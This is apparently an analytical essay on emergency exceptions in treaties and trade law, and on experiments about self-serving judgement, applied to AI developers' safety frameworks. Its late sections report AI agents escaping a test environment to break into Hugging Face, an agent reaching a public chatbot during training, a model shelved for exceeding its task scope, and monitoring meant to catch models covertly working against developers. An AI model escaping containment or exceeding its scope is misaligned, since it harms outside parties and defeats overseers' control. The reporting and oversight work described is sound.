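Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency, a step lawyers call derogation. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government must first officially proclaim an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". It may suspend rights only as far as the crisis strictly requires, and it may never suspend the bans on torture and slavery. It must also tell the UN secretary-general which rights it has suspended, why, and when the measures will end.

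In *Emergency and Escape*, Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011) collected nearly 600 cases in which 33 states derogated from the Covenant or from the European or American convention on human rights. Peru alone accounts for 264, partly because its constitution limits each state of emergency to sixty days. The researchers therefore asked whether a state had derogated at all in a given year. Their main sample covers 1,193 country-years between 1977 and 2007 in which a party to at least one of the treaties faced an emergency. The state derogated in about 20% of them.

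The study used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a derogation, and allowed for repeated observations of the same country. Controlling for all the rival explanations, the coefficient for a stable democracy is 0.927, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. For a country whose courts can rule on the executive's actions, it is 0.683, which roughly doubles them. The two factors seem to work together, since stable democracies without such courts had about one-seventh the odds of those with them and were statistically indistinguishable from undemocratic states with weak courts.

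Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that governments derogate mainly to reassure voters and judges at home. A formal notice presents the restrictions as lawful and temporary, and gives voters and judges dates and limits to hold the government to. Governments that don't need to reassure them have less reason to file one, since they can violate the treaty without giving notice. The notices support this reading. Stable democracies more often specified which rights they were suspending and for how long, and countries with strong courts more often gave a duration.

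The sample has a selection problem, because governments influence whether a country is in an emergency. The researchers found no evidence that governments created crises in order to derogate, and their results held when they modelled how country-years entered the sample. A bigger limitation is that every treaty they studied has an escape clause. They can compare governments that used the clause with those that didn't, but they cannot show how much better or worse governments would have behaved without it.

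Two of their other results bear on erosion. States that had derogated recently were more likely to do so again. This could reflect habituation, but it could also reflect long emergencies, since among stable democracies with strong courts, long derogations went with severe political violence. Israel, for example, has derogated continuously since 1991. The researchers also checked whether states copied others in their region and found no important effect. This is some evidence against contagion, but a government gains no competitive advantage by detaining suspects without trial and so puts little pressure on its neighbours to follow, whereas a developer that drops a slow safety test does put pressure on its rivals.

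Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, compared governments' rights violations during derogations with their violations at other times, using a global sample from 1981 to 2008. Autocracies committed more violations during derogations, both of rights the Covenant allows governments to suspend and of rights it never does. Regimes between autocracy and democracy committed more violations of some rights of each kind. Democracies showed no statistically significant change. Neumayer concludes that the treaty fails where constraint is most needed.

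Governments derogate in bad times, so some of the extra violations in autocracies may come from the crisis and would have happened without a notice. The result for democracies is also limited, because a real but modest change can fail to reach statistical significance.

*Pandemic Pass?*, a study of derogations during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that the earlier pattern, in which democracies derogated most, did not hold. Guatemala and Peru were among the states that derogated most. The study also found that states which imposed emergency measures without derogating did worse on human rights. Perhaps filing a formal notice restrained governments, but governments that intended to behave well may also have been more willing to file one.

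Formal exceptions seem to work best when someone with power over the claimant reads the notice and can act on it, which is probably the most relevant lesson for AI developers. A developer has no voters, and few courts or regulators can yet strike down its use of a competitor clause. Its board, staff, customers and investors would therefore have to do more to review such claims and act on them.

### Who decides that an exception applies

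The sharpest dispute over self-judged exceptions in trade law concerns national security. Article XXI of the GATT allows a country to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". The country need not compensate anyone. Countries still used this exception fairly sparingly for decades, although the lack of required compensation alone should have led them to use it all the time. They probably held back because each feared what the others would do with the same freedom.

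A WTO panel first ruled on the clause in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail to countries such as Kazakhstan. Russia replied that it alone could judge its security needs and that the panel had no power to examine them. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, agreed that panels could not review such a claim.

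The panel held that it could decide whether there was a war or other emergency in international relations, because that is a matter of fact. Russia could define its essential security interests and decide what was necessary to protect them, so long as it acted in good faith and the measures had some plausible connection to those interests. Russia won on this test, since its relations with Ukraine were clearly an emergency.

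The United States lost on a similar test in December 2022. It had imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium in 2018, arguing that imports were weakening industries its security depended on. Panels hearing complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey found that the situation was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. The American government rejected the rulings and said the WTO had no authority to second-guess a country's security decisions. It then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments to it. The rulings have therefore had no binding effect.

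The panels' way of dividing the question would suit competitor clauses fairly well. An outside reviewer could decide whether a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and leave the developer some discretion over how to respond. But the steel dispute shows that a reviewer's authority can fail just when a powerful claimant loses. Negotiators of the whaling and ozone treaties gave different answers about who should judge.

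### Where AI differs from trade

Rosendorff and Milner study two identical countries. They acknowledge that unequal countries would disagree about the fee, and that a government easily captured by special interests would want a lower fee. AI developers differ widely in size, money and distance from the frontier, so they would probably disagree in the same way. There are also only about a dozen published frameworks. Members of a small group can monitor one another more easily than members of a large one, but a single exit matters much more. And no one will soon have 1,193 comparable cases from which to estimate the effect of a clause.

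Trade agreements and shared safety thresholds also differ in how violations can be punished. A country can answer a broken trade promise with a tariff on the offender's goods. If a developer answers a rival's defection by dropping its own safeguards, most of the harm falls on the public. It would therefore be dangerous to carry out the threat that sustains the agreement in the model. Customers, insurers or regulators could impose a less damaging penalty, but then the agreement would no longer depend only on the developers.

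Developers that can hide their conduct can avoid the fee. In Rosendorff and Milner's account, the institution's main job is to confirm that a party has paid and to tell the others. Suppose a developer can skip the official exit and secretly lower its safeguards, and others discover this with probability *q*. In the earlier example, a developer loses 8 if discovered, so its expected loss from secrecy is 8*q*. A developer facing the shock will pay a fee of 5 only if 8*q* is greater than 5, so others must catch more than 62.5% of secret exits. With a fee of 3, they must catch more than 37.5%. If they catch fewer than 25%, cheating is worthwhile even in ordinary rounds, where the gain is 2. Higher fees therefore require better inspection, and a company that imposes the full fee on itself while its rivals cheat undetected only puts itself at a disadvantage.

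The most serious omission is irreversible harm. The case for a temporary exit assumes that the parties can go back to where they were. A government can do that by repealing a tariff, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Arms control treaties rarely allow a temporary exit. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the agreements on strategic arms had no such clause, though some let a party withdraw after giving notice. They argue that arms control faces fewer sudden pressures at home, partly because the armed forces often help to negotiate the terms. Irreversibility may matter just as much, because a rival cannot easily undo what a country builds during a year without limits.

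The model's payoffs also cover only the parties to the agreement. Suppose an exit exposes outsiders to a 1% chance of a disaster whose harm to them is 2,000 on the example's scale. The expected harm is 20, nearly twice what the claimant gains from the exit in the shock. A fee of 20 would make the claimant take that harm into account, but it is well above the ceiling of 8, so the claimant would defect instead of paying. No fee can therefore both reflect the danger and keep the claimant in the agreement. For harms of this size, somebody would need the power to refuse the exit before it happens.

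## Experiments on self-serving judgement and the spread of rule-breaking

In the trade models, a government knows how badly it needs an exception, but others can't see this. In practice, claimants may also misjudge their own case. If they do, a fee does less to separate emergencies from convenient excuses, because a party that has wrongly convinced itself of an emergency will pay as readily as a party that faces a real one.

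### The same case from two sides

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues ran an experiment based on a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Public policy and law students received a file of testimony, police reports and maps, and were told that their opponents had the same file. Each student privately wrote down a fair settlement and a guess at the award set by a judge who had read the same materials, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000. The students learned only at the end that the judge had awarded $30,560.

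Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle out of court. Both sides lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement, and if they never agreed, the judge's award applied. The stakes were small, since $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, according to lecture notes by the economist Autor (2006), *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*.

*Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) reports an experiment in which some students learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant before reading the case file, and others learned only after reading it and writing down their estimates. Plaintiffs' and defendants' estimates differed significantly when the students knew their roles first. Pairs in this group also took longer to settle, and about 28% never settled, compared with about 6% of the other pairs. Private information can't explain this, because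 everyone had the same file.

An earlier version of the experiment, in 1993, found a large bias among 160 students who all knew their roles from the start. Plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did. The settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher, a difference of more than half the judge's award.

The effect on settlement is less certain than these figures suggest. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call their replication a success, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect. Calling it a success seems generous, though the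 difference was in the same direction as in 1995.

People can become biased even when they have nothing to gain. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise with 391 students at two leading American law schools. Groups of three acted out a Supreme Court argument in an insider-trading case, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one sitting as the judge. The roles were effectively random. In an anonymous survey afterwards, over half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The judges fell in between.

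In most semesters, the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less. Those who had known it for five days were, if anything, slightly less divided. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" because the students had finished arguing and no longer had a motive to favour their side. An engineer at an AI company could similarly come to overrate the company's safeguards without thinking about its share price.

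Spamann also explains how an experiment can detect bias when nobody knows the right answer. The true probability of a government victory is a single number, so if two randomly assigned groups give systematically different estimates, at least one group must be wrong. Similarly, if two AI developers each conclude that the other has weaker safeguards, at least one of them must be wrong. An outsider could detect this by asking both for private ratings, without inspecting either company's safeguards.

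A study of a football match examined a judgement even more like the one a competitor clause requires. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes how researchers in 1954 asked Princeton and Dartmouth students to count the fouls in a rough game between their universities. Students from each university counted fewer fouls by their own team than the other university's students did. The students had chosen their universities, so this was not a controlled experiment, but they were all counting the same events.

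### Fair shares and convenient comparisons

Claims of unequal burden depend on what people regard as a fair share. In a 1979 experiment that Babcock and colleagues also describe, participants imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten, then decided what the second person should earn. Those told that they had worked the ten hours themselves asked for $35.24 on average, while those told that the other person had worked them thought $30.29 was enough.

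Pay in proportion to hours would have been $35.71, and equal pay would have been $25. Those who had worked longer gave answers very close to the proportional amount, while the others' answers were about halfway between the two. Both rules are defensible, so people could choose an answer that suited them without being unreasonable.

People have the same freedom when they choose comparisons. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study in which union and school board representatives in Pennsylvania listed the districts they considered comparable to their own. Unions tended to list better-paid districts than the boards did, and strikes were more common where the lists differed more. Autor notes that the representatives may have answered strategically, and that some third factor could explain both the lists and the strikes. AI developers have a similar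 choice when they select the baseline for marginal risk.

Climate negotiators seem to behave similarly. In *On the Self-Interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2010) surveyed people around the world who were involved in climate policy about equity rules such as equal emissions per person, cuts in proportion to current emissions, and payment according to past pollution. How much respondents thought each country or region supported a rule could largely be explained by what the rule would cost that country or region. The respondents are a relevant group, but the survey measured perceived support, and it can't separate sincere bias from bargaining tactics.

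### Choosing not to know

A claimant can also avoid finding out whether its conduct does harm. Kuang, Dana and Weber tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. Participants could take $6 and leave $1 for a stranger, or take $5 and leave $5. When they could see what the stranger would receive, about three-quarters chose the equal split.

In another version, participants saw only their own payoffs. The $6 option might leave the stranger with $1 or with $5, and participants could click to find out for free. About 44% did not click, and selfish choices became much more common when the $6 option left the stranger with $1. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations. A review of many such experiments by Vu and colleagues, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), found that about 40% of participants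 avoided the information and that the option to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by about 16 percentage points. Some of the 40% were probably indifferent or in a hurry, so the drop in altruism is the better measure of self-serving avoidance.

A rule that imposes duties only on people who know a certain fact gives them a reason not to find it out. Anthropic's Appendix A creates this incentive, though there is no sign that the company avoids evidence about its rivals. The incentive would disappear if the stricter duty still applied when the company was uncertain.

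Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version of the experiment by Kuang and colleagues, in which two people decided. The stranger got $1 if both chose the selfish option and $5 if either chose the fair one. Each decider was much more likely to be selfish than when deciding alone. Each could reason that the other might still prevent the harm, which resembles the claim that one developer's contribution is negligible.

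The excuse is partly true, since a selfish choice does no damage if the other decider is fair. But if half of the other deciders are selfish, a selfish choice gains its maker $1 and costs the stranger an average of 0.5 × $4 = $2. This is less than the harm a single decider would cause, but still twice the gain.

### How one breach leads to others

Many people cooperate only if others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, measured this with 44 students in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 to every member, so it returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. Students stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three.

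About half of the participants gave more when others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Even those who responded to others typically gave a little less than the others' average, which can be enough to erode cooperation over time. If everybody gives 90% of the previous round's average, a starting contribution of 10 tokens falls to about 3.5 after ten rounds, although nobody has decided to stop cooperating. This decline is more gradual than the cascade of trigger numbers, but it can start without a reckless developer.

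Later experiments have found the pattern many times, but researchers dispute its meaning. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments*, had people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. Participants still gave more when the computers did, which suggests that many had misunderstood the game or were copying the computers' contributions. Companies with analysts are less likely to be confused about their own payoffs. They still have reason to watch what others do, but the laboratory figure of one half is weak evidence of how many would follow.

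Outside the laboratory, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, attached flyers to bicycles parked in an alley in the Dutch city of Groningen, beside a sign that prohibited graffiti. When the wall was clean, 33% of cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground or hung it on another bicycle. When graffiti covered the wall, 69% did. In another test, an envelope visibly containing a €5 note stuck out of a mailbox. Passers-by stole it 13% of the time when the mailbox was clean and 27% when it had graffiti.

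Seeing one rule broken therefore led people to break a different one, which copying the same act does not explain. Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation*, also found in three field experiments that violations encouraged further violations, including of other norms. But when they varied how much people could gain by misbehaving, disorder encouraged violations only when little was at stake. Far more than €5 is at stake in a frontier developer's safety decisions. The result suggests that general rule-breaking would affect small lapses, such as a late report, more than a decision to release a dangerous model, which depends more on competition.

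Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022), in *Social Proximity and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, removed competition. Participants decided repeatedly whether to give money to a charity or take money from it, and they could observe others' choices. Nobody could reward or punish them, and another person's taking did not put them at a disadvantage. When participants knew of no connection to the people they observed, they followed bad examples and ignored good ones, so compliance eroded quickly. When they knew they had something in common with those people, they followed both kinds of example and the erosion stopped.

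This experiment separates two of the possible routes of erosion, because participants copied one another without any pressure to keep up. It also bears on Amodei's hope for a "Race to the Top", which requires developers to copy restraint at least as readily as exceptions. That seems more likely among companies that see themselves as part of the same project than among companies that regard one another as irresponsible. Several leading AI developers have publicly described their rivals as irresponsible.

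### Remedies for biased judgement

Telling people about the bias doesn't work. In earlier research that Babcock and colleagues summarise, disputants who learned about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Babcock and colleagues therefore tried a more specific approach in *Creating Convergence*, giving the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asking half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

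In the ordinary condition, 35% of the 26 pairs failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs (4%) who had listed their weaknesses. The average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and average legal costs fell by about half. The samples were small, but differences of this size would rarely arise by chance.

Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, repeated the exercise with 468 students from twelve law schools, who acted as lawyers for the two sides. As before, listing weaknesses made their predictions of the award less biased. It did not correct their views of a fair settlement. Students who scored high on dislike of ambiguity were more biased on both questions, though the exercise improved their predictions too.

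Stark and Milyavsky also review other attempts, including one in which students playing prosecutors or defence counsel could earn €100 for an accurate prediction.

| Remedy | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the bias | Disputants in the motorcycle case | No effect on bias or settlement |
| Reminder to be neutral | Law students, after a mock Supreme Court argument | No detectable effect |
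| €100 for an accurate prediction | Students acting as prosecutor or defence counsel | Bias remained |
| Listing weaknesses | 49 pairs of business students | Failures to settle fell from 35% to 4% |
| Listing weaknesses | 468 law students acting as counsel | Less biased predictions; views of fairness still biased |
| Listing weaknesses | Practising lawyers with real cases | No improvement |

The failure to debias practising lawyers is the most worrying result. The paper suggests that a deeper investment in real cases may make people harder to debias. An AI developer could still write down the best case against its own exception, which would take very little effort, but the evidence doesn't justify treating that exercise as a substitute for outside review.

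Outside reviewers may also be swayed by other people's expectations. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) in which interrogators who had been told that either 80% or 20% of suspects were guilty questioned people about a mock theft. Other participants then listened to recordings of the interviews. They judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, and 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence. The difference could be due to chance (p < 0.08), but it points to a real danger that an evaluator who sees only the tests a company chose to run may absorb the company's expectations. Reviewers of an exception claim should therefore be able to design their own tests.

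### Punishment and agreements

Even people who judge their own case correctly may break a rule that others are breaking. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had students in Zurich play a game like the one with 20 tokens. The students could pay to reduce other group members' earnings in ten rounds, but not in another ten. Among students who stayed in the same group, about four-fifths contributed everything in the last round with punishment, and about half contributed nothing in the last round without it.

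Punishing others cost students money and, in the final round, could bring no future benefit. Many punished anyway, and the expectation of this kept the others contributing. The result does not hold everywhere. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment across Societies*, ran similar games in sixteen cities and found that in some of them people often punished those who had contributed the most, and cooperation improved much less. Rivals might likewise punish a careful AI developer that embarrasses them.

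Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared agreements with and without sanctions. Groups of eight students drew on a shared resource whose returns fell if they overused it. In one series, groups that could neither talk nor punish earned about 21% of the maximum they could have gained from the resource over what they could earn elsewhere. One opportunity to talk raised this to about 55%, and repeated opportunities raised it to about 73%. Talking did not bind the students to what they agreed, so these results are strong evidence that voluntary commitments can be effective.

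Groups that could punish but not talk did worse than groups that could do neither. They restrained themselves a little more, but the fees and fines left them with only about 9% of the possible return. Groups that talked once and chose their own system of sanctions did best. They kept about 90% of the possible return after costs and broke their agreements about 4% of the time. Groups that talked once and chose not to adopt sanctions broke theirs about 42% of the time.

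The last comparison involves only a few groups. Those that chose sanctions may also have been more cooperative to begin with, so the sanctions probably explain only part of the difference. Still, these experiments support sanctions that the parties have designed together over retaliation by whoever feels wronged. OpenAI's competitor clause contains no agreed sanctions and does not require OpenAI to talk to the rival before invoking it. A duty to consult the rival first would add little burden and might also correct mistakes about the rival's safeguards.

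### When nobody knows where the danger begins

People are also more likely to keep to a threshold when they know where it is. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg put 400 students into groups of ten, which had to contribute enough to prevent a collective loss. Groups that knew the required amount usually succeeded. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when the required amount was uncertain.

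A simplified example shows why. Suppose ten players each lose 20 unless they contribute at least 100 in total. If nine have given 10 each, the tenth can avoid losing 20 by giving 10, so contributing is worthwhile as long as the others do. Now suppose the required amount is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150. Within this range, each unit a player gives lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. This saves the player an average of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 but costs them 1. It saves the group 2, so each player wants the others to contribute but is better off not contributing.

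In this example, the incentive changes when the range becomes less than 20 units wide. For a range of 10 units, each unit given lowers the chance of the loss by ten percentage points and saves the giver an expected 2 units. Barrett and Dannenberg tested such a boundary in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Groups often avoided the loss when the uncertainty was below the boundary, and almost always failed when it was above. Reducing the uncertainty may therefore achieve nothing unless the reduction is large enough to cross the boundary.

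Thresholds for AI are probably too imprecise, as Anthropic's trouble with its own research threshold suggests. Developers can write more precise ones, but a precise number helps only if people believe that the danger begins near it. If they think the number is arbitrary, going slightly past it will seem harmless.

A vague threshold also leaves more room for biased judgement. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports bargaining experiments with costly strikes, in which biased views of fairness predicted longer strikes and complexity made the bias worse. A claimant facing a vague threshold would have less reason to comply and would find it easier to believe that it already does. This is an inference, because Barrett and Dannenberg's players contributed money and did not argue for exemptions.

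### From students to companies and states

Most of these participants were students playing for a few dollars. Higher stakes could make people more careful, and the €100 prize was meant to test that, but €100 is trivial for a company. Stark and Milyavsky discuss the best evidence from expensive decisions, a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California. Plaintiffs had turned down a settlement offer at least as good as the result at trial in 61% of the cases. Defendants made the corresponding mistake in only 24%, but it cost them $1.14 million on average, compared with $43,100 for plaintiffs. Averaged over all the cases, defendants' mistakes cost about ten times as much.

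Neither the lawyers' years of experience nor the rank of their law schools affected how often these mistakes happened. But cases reach trial only if someone refuses to settle, so the sample probably contains an unusual number of overconfident people. Some of the refusals may also have been reasonable gambles that turned out badly.

Landeo describes a theoretical model, which she developed with two colleagues, in which biased expectations about court cases lead potential injurers to spend less on preventing accidents. A company that is too confident of winning a lawsuit has less reason to pay for precautions. The model has not been tested on AI developers, but it shows how self-serving judgement could reduce safety long before anybody claims an exception.

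Unlike the students, organisations have lawyers, boards and committees, which could correct an individual's bias or entrench it. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a philosophical paper on such experiments, observes that people find biased beliefs much easier to maintain when all their peers share them. Employees of an AI company read the same internal assessments and often own shares in the company. Its lawyers are also unlikely to be neutral, since law students who merely acted as counsel became biased within an hour.

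After hearing the same arguments, Spamann's student judges held views that fell between those of the two advocates. This modestly supports giving the decision on an exception to people who never had to argue for it. That would exclude the executives who propose the exception and perhaps the board that appointed them.

Laboratory participants also stated their beliefs in private, whereas a company or government speaks to rivals, regulators and investors. It may already know that its case is weak, and then listing the weaknesses can't help. Babcock and colleagues also note that some parties to real disputes care about precedents. A developer might refuse to use a valid exception because it does not want its rivals to use the same one. Participants in a single 30-minute negotiation have no reason to show that kind of restraint.

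## What AI developers have done when a threshold was costly

No developer appears to have publicly used a competitor clause. OpenAI adopted its clause in April 2025 and must announce any use of it, but no announcement has come to light. Developers may fear setting a precedent, and they may also be unable to meet the conditions. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI complained of making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Its clause requires it to confirm "rigorously" that a rival's safeguards are weaker, which a company in that position can hardly do.

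When a rule has been inconvenient, developers have more often argued that it didn't cover the case, or rewritten it.

### Models that the rule supposedly did not cover

In mid-April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). That same week, the company promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI decides which of its models are frontier models, so it alone judged whether the promise applied.

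The claim has some basis, since OpenAI had already reported on stronger reasoning models, and a full report on every lesser model takes up the time of people who could be studying more dangerous ones. But OpenAI had also published reports on o3-mini, a small model, and Operator, a product that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, and by that standard GPT-4.1 should have had one too. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, complained to Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations.

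Google had used a similar argument a few weeks earlier. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish the model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, until April. Google justified the delay by saying the first release was experimental. People were already using the model, so any danger had begun before the card was published. There is no evidence that OpenAI was copying Google, but in both cases whether the duty applied depended on a label the company chose.

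GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without protections against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required at that level. If the allegation was correct, OpenAI had also broken California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those protections for models that combine High cyber capability with the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

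Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but no such rule applies to a developer interpreting its own framework unless a regulator takes up the case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties separately from its older framework, and notes that the older one may go beyond what the law requires. If regulators accept that separation, OpenAI could later depart from a stricter promise in the older framework without breaking the law.

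### Rules that changed shortly before they applied

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard set the protection against theft that the company required for models past certain capability thresholds. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people in the company whom a foreign state has recruited or coerced. That day, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard.

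Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing the model. For automated research, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which could happen without anyone stealing a model.

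The argument about sabotage is sound. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a thief could publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic couldn't recall the published copy, whereas it can fix a jailbreak. It is also only partly reassuring that few people could steal the weights. If 50 employees could do so and each had an independent 0.1% chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%.

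The timing looks suspicious, but a company is also most likely to examine its requirements closely when a deadline is near. It may find one that protects against nothing relevant, or one that it can't meet. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic could have met the older wording on the day it released Claude Opus 4. Knowing this would help them judge whether the change was a correction or an exception. Anthropic did change the rule before the release and publish its reasons. No other developer is known to have copied the change.

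OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion as a category of risk. The company stopped assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead. A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. Bogen was worried about a pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approach it. The latest draft of the EU's Code of Practice had also made some tests for disinformation risks voluntary, which worried some members of the European Parliament. OpenAI and the Code's drafters may have influenced each other, or both may have concluded that the tests were poor.

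Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the revised framework also dropped the requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned models, which are versions with extra training for a particular purpose. He was still glad that OpenAI had updated the framework, and noted that it didn't strictly have to.

Critics feared that other companies would cite Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite as a reason to drop their own commitments to pause. None is known to have done so, but few had made a clear one. Over the rest of 2026, the best-known decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic went in the opposite direction.

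### Training pauses and withheld models

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its training. Its agents had escaped from a test environment to break into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that the model Astra might be at the Critical grade. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both developments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model that reaches Critical while it is still in development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

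OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It also put its largest planned run on hold, until 28 August according to its *Path to Astra*. In early September it began a limited release of Astra with restrictions on its hacking abilities. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a published threshold working as written.

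Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token (the pieces of text that a model processes) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. This adds roughly 20% to the computing cost, so a rival that skipped the monitoring could do about 20% more training for the same money. OpenAI accepted the cost and did not cite any rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to avoid it.

The monitoring came too late for Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been running it on the model that escaped because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI did not need to claim an exception because it did not think the model was dangerous enough to require monitoring, but an honest mistake like this exposes the public as much as a dishonest excuse would.

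In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents. In one of them, an agent got access to a public chatbot during a training task.

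OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model, because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No capability threshold obviously required this, since the framework's grades describe how much damage a model could do and the problem here was the model's behavior.

Anthropic also seems to have acted by choice when it moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects from teams that develop new capabilities. Its policy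 did not clearly require the delay, because Appendix A requires one only if Anthropic has a lead or all its closest competitors are being careful.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, is sceptical of Anthropic's pretraining delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can see when pretraining begins, and its products still came out on time. Its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. But the post accepts that Anthropic really did postpone something, because the company's October prospectus told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

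In the same October post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, this delay may have hurt the company more than the six-week one did, though it attracted less attention.

These cases count against the view that competition always pushes developers to do the minimum. But in most of them, companies held back because they judged it wise. A harder test would be a company that believed its model was safe but stopped because its own rule required it to. No public case clearly fits that description.

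### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and have continuing access to its systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would match this commitment.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro describes their tasks:

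- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI carries out after training.
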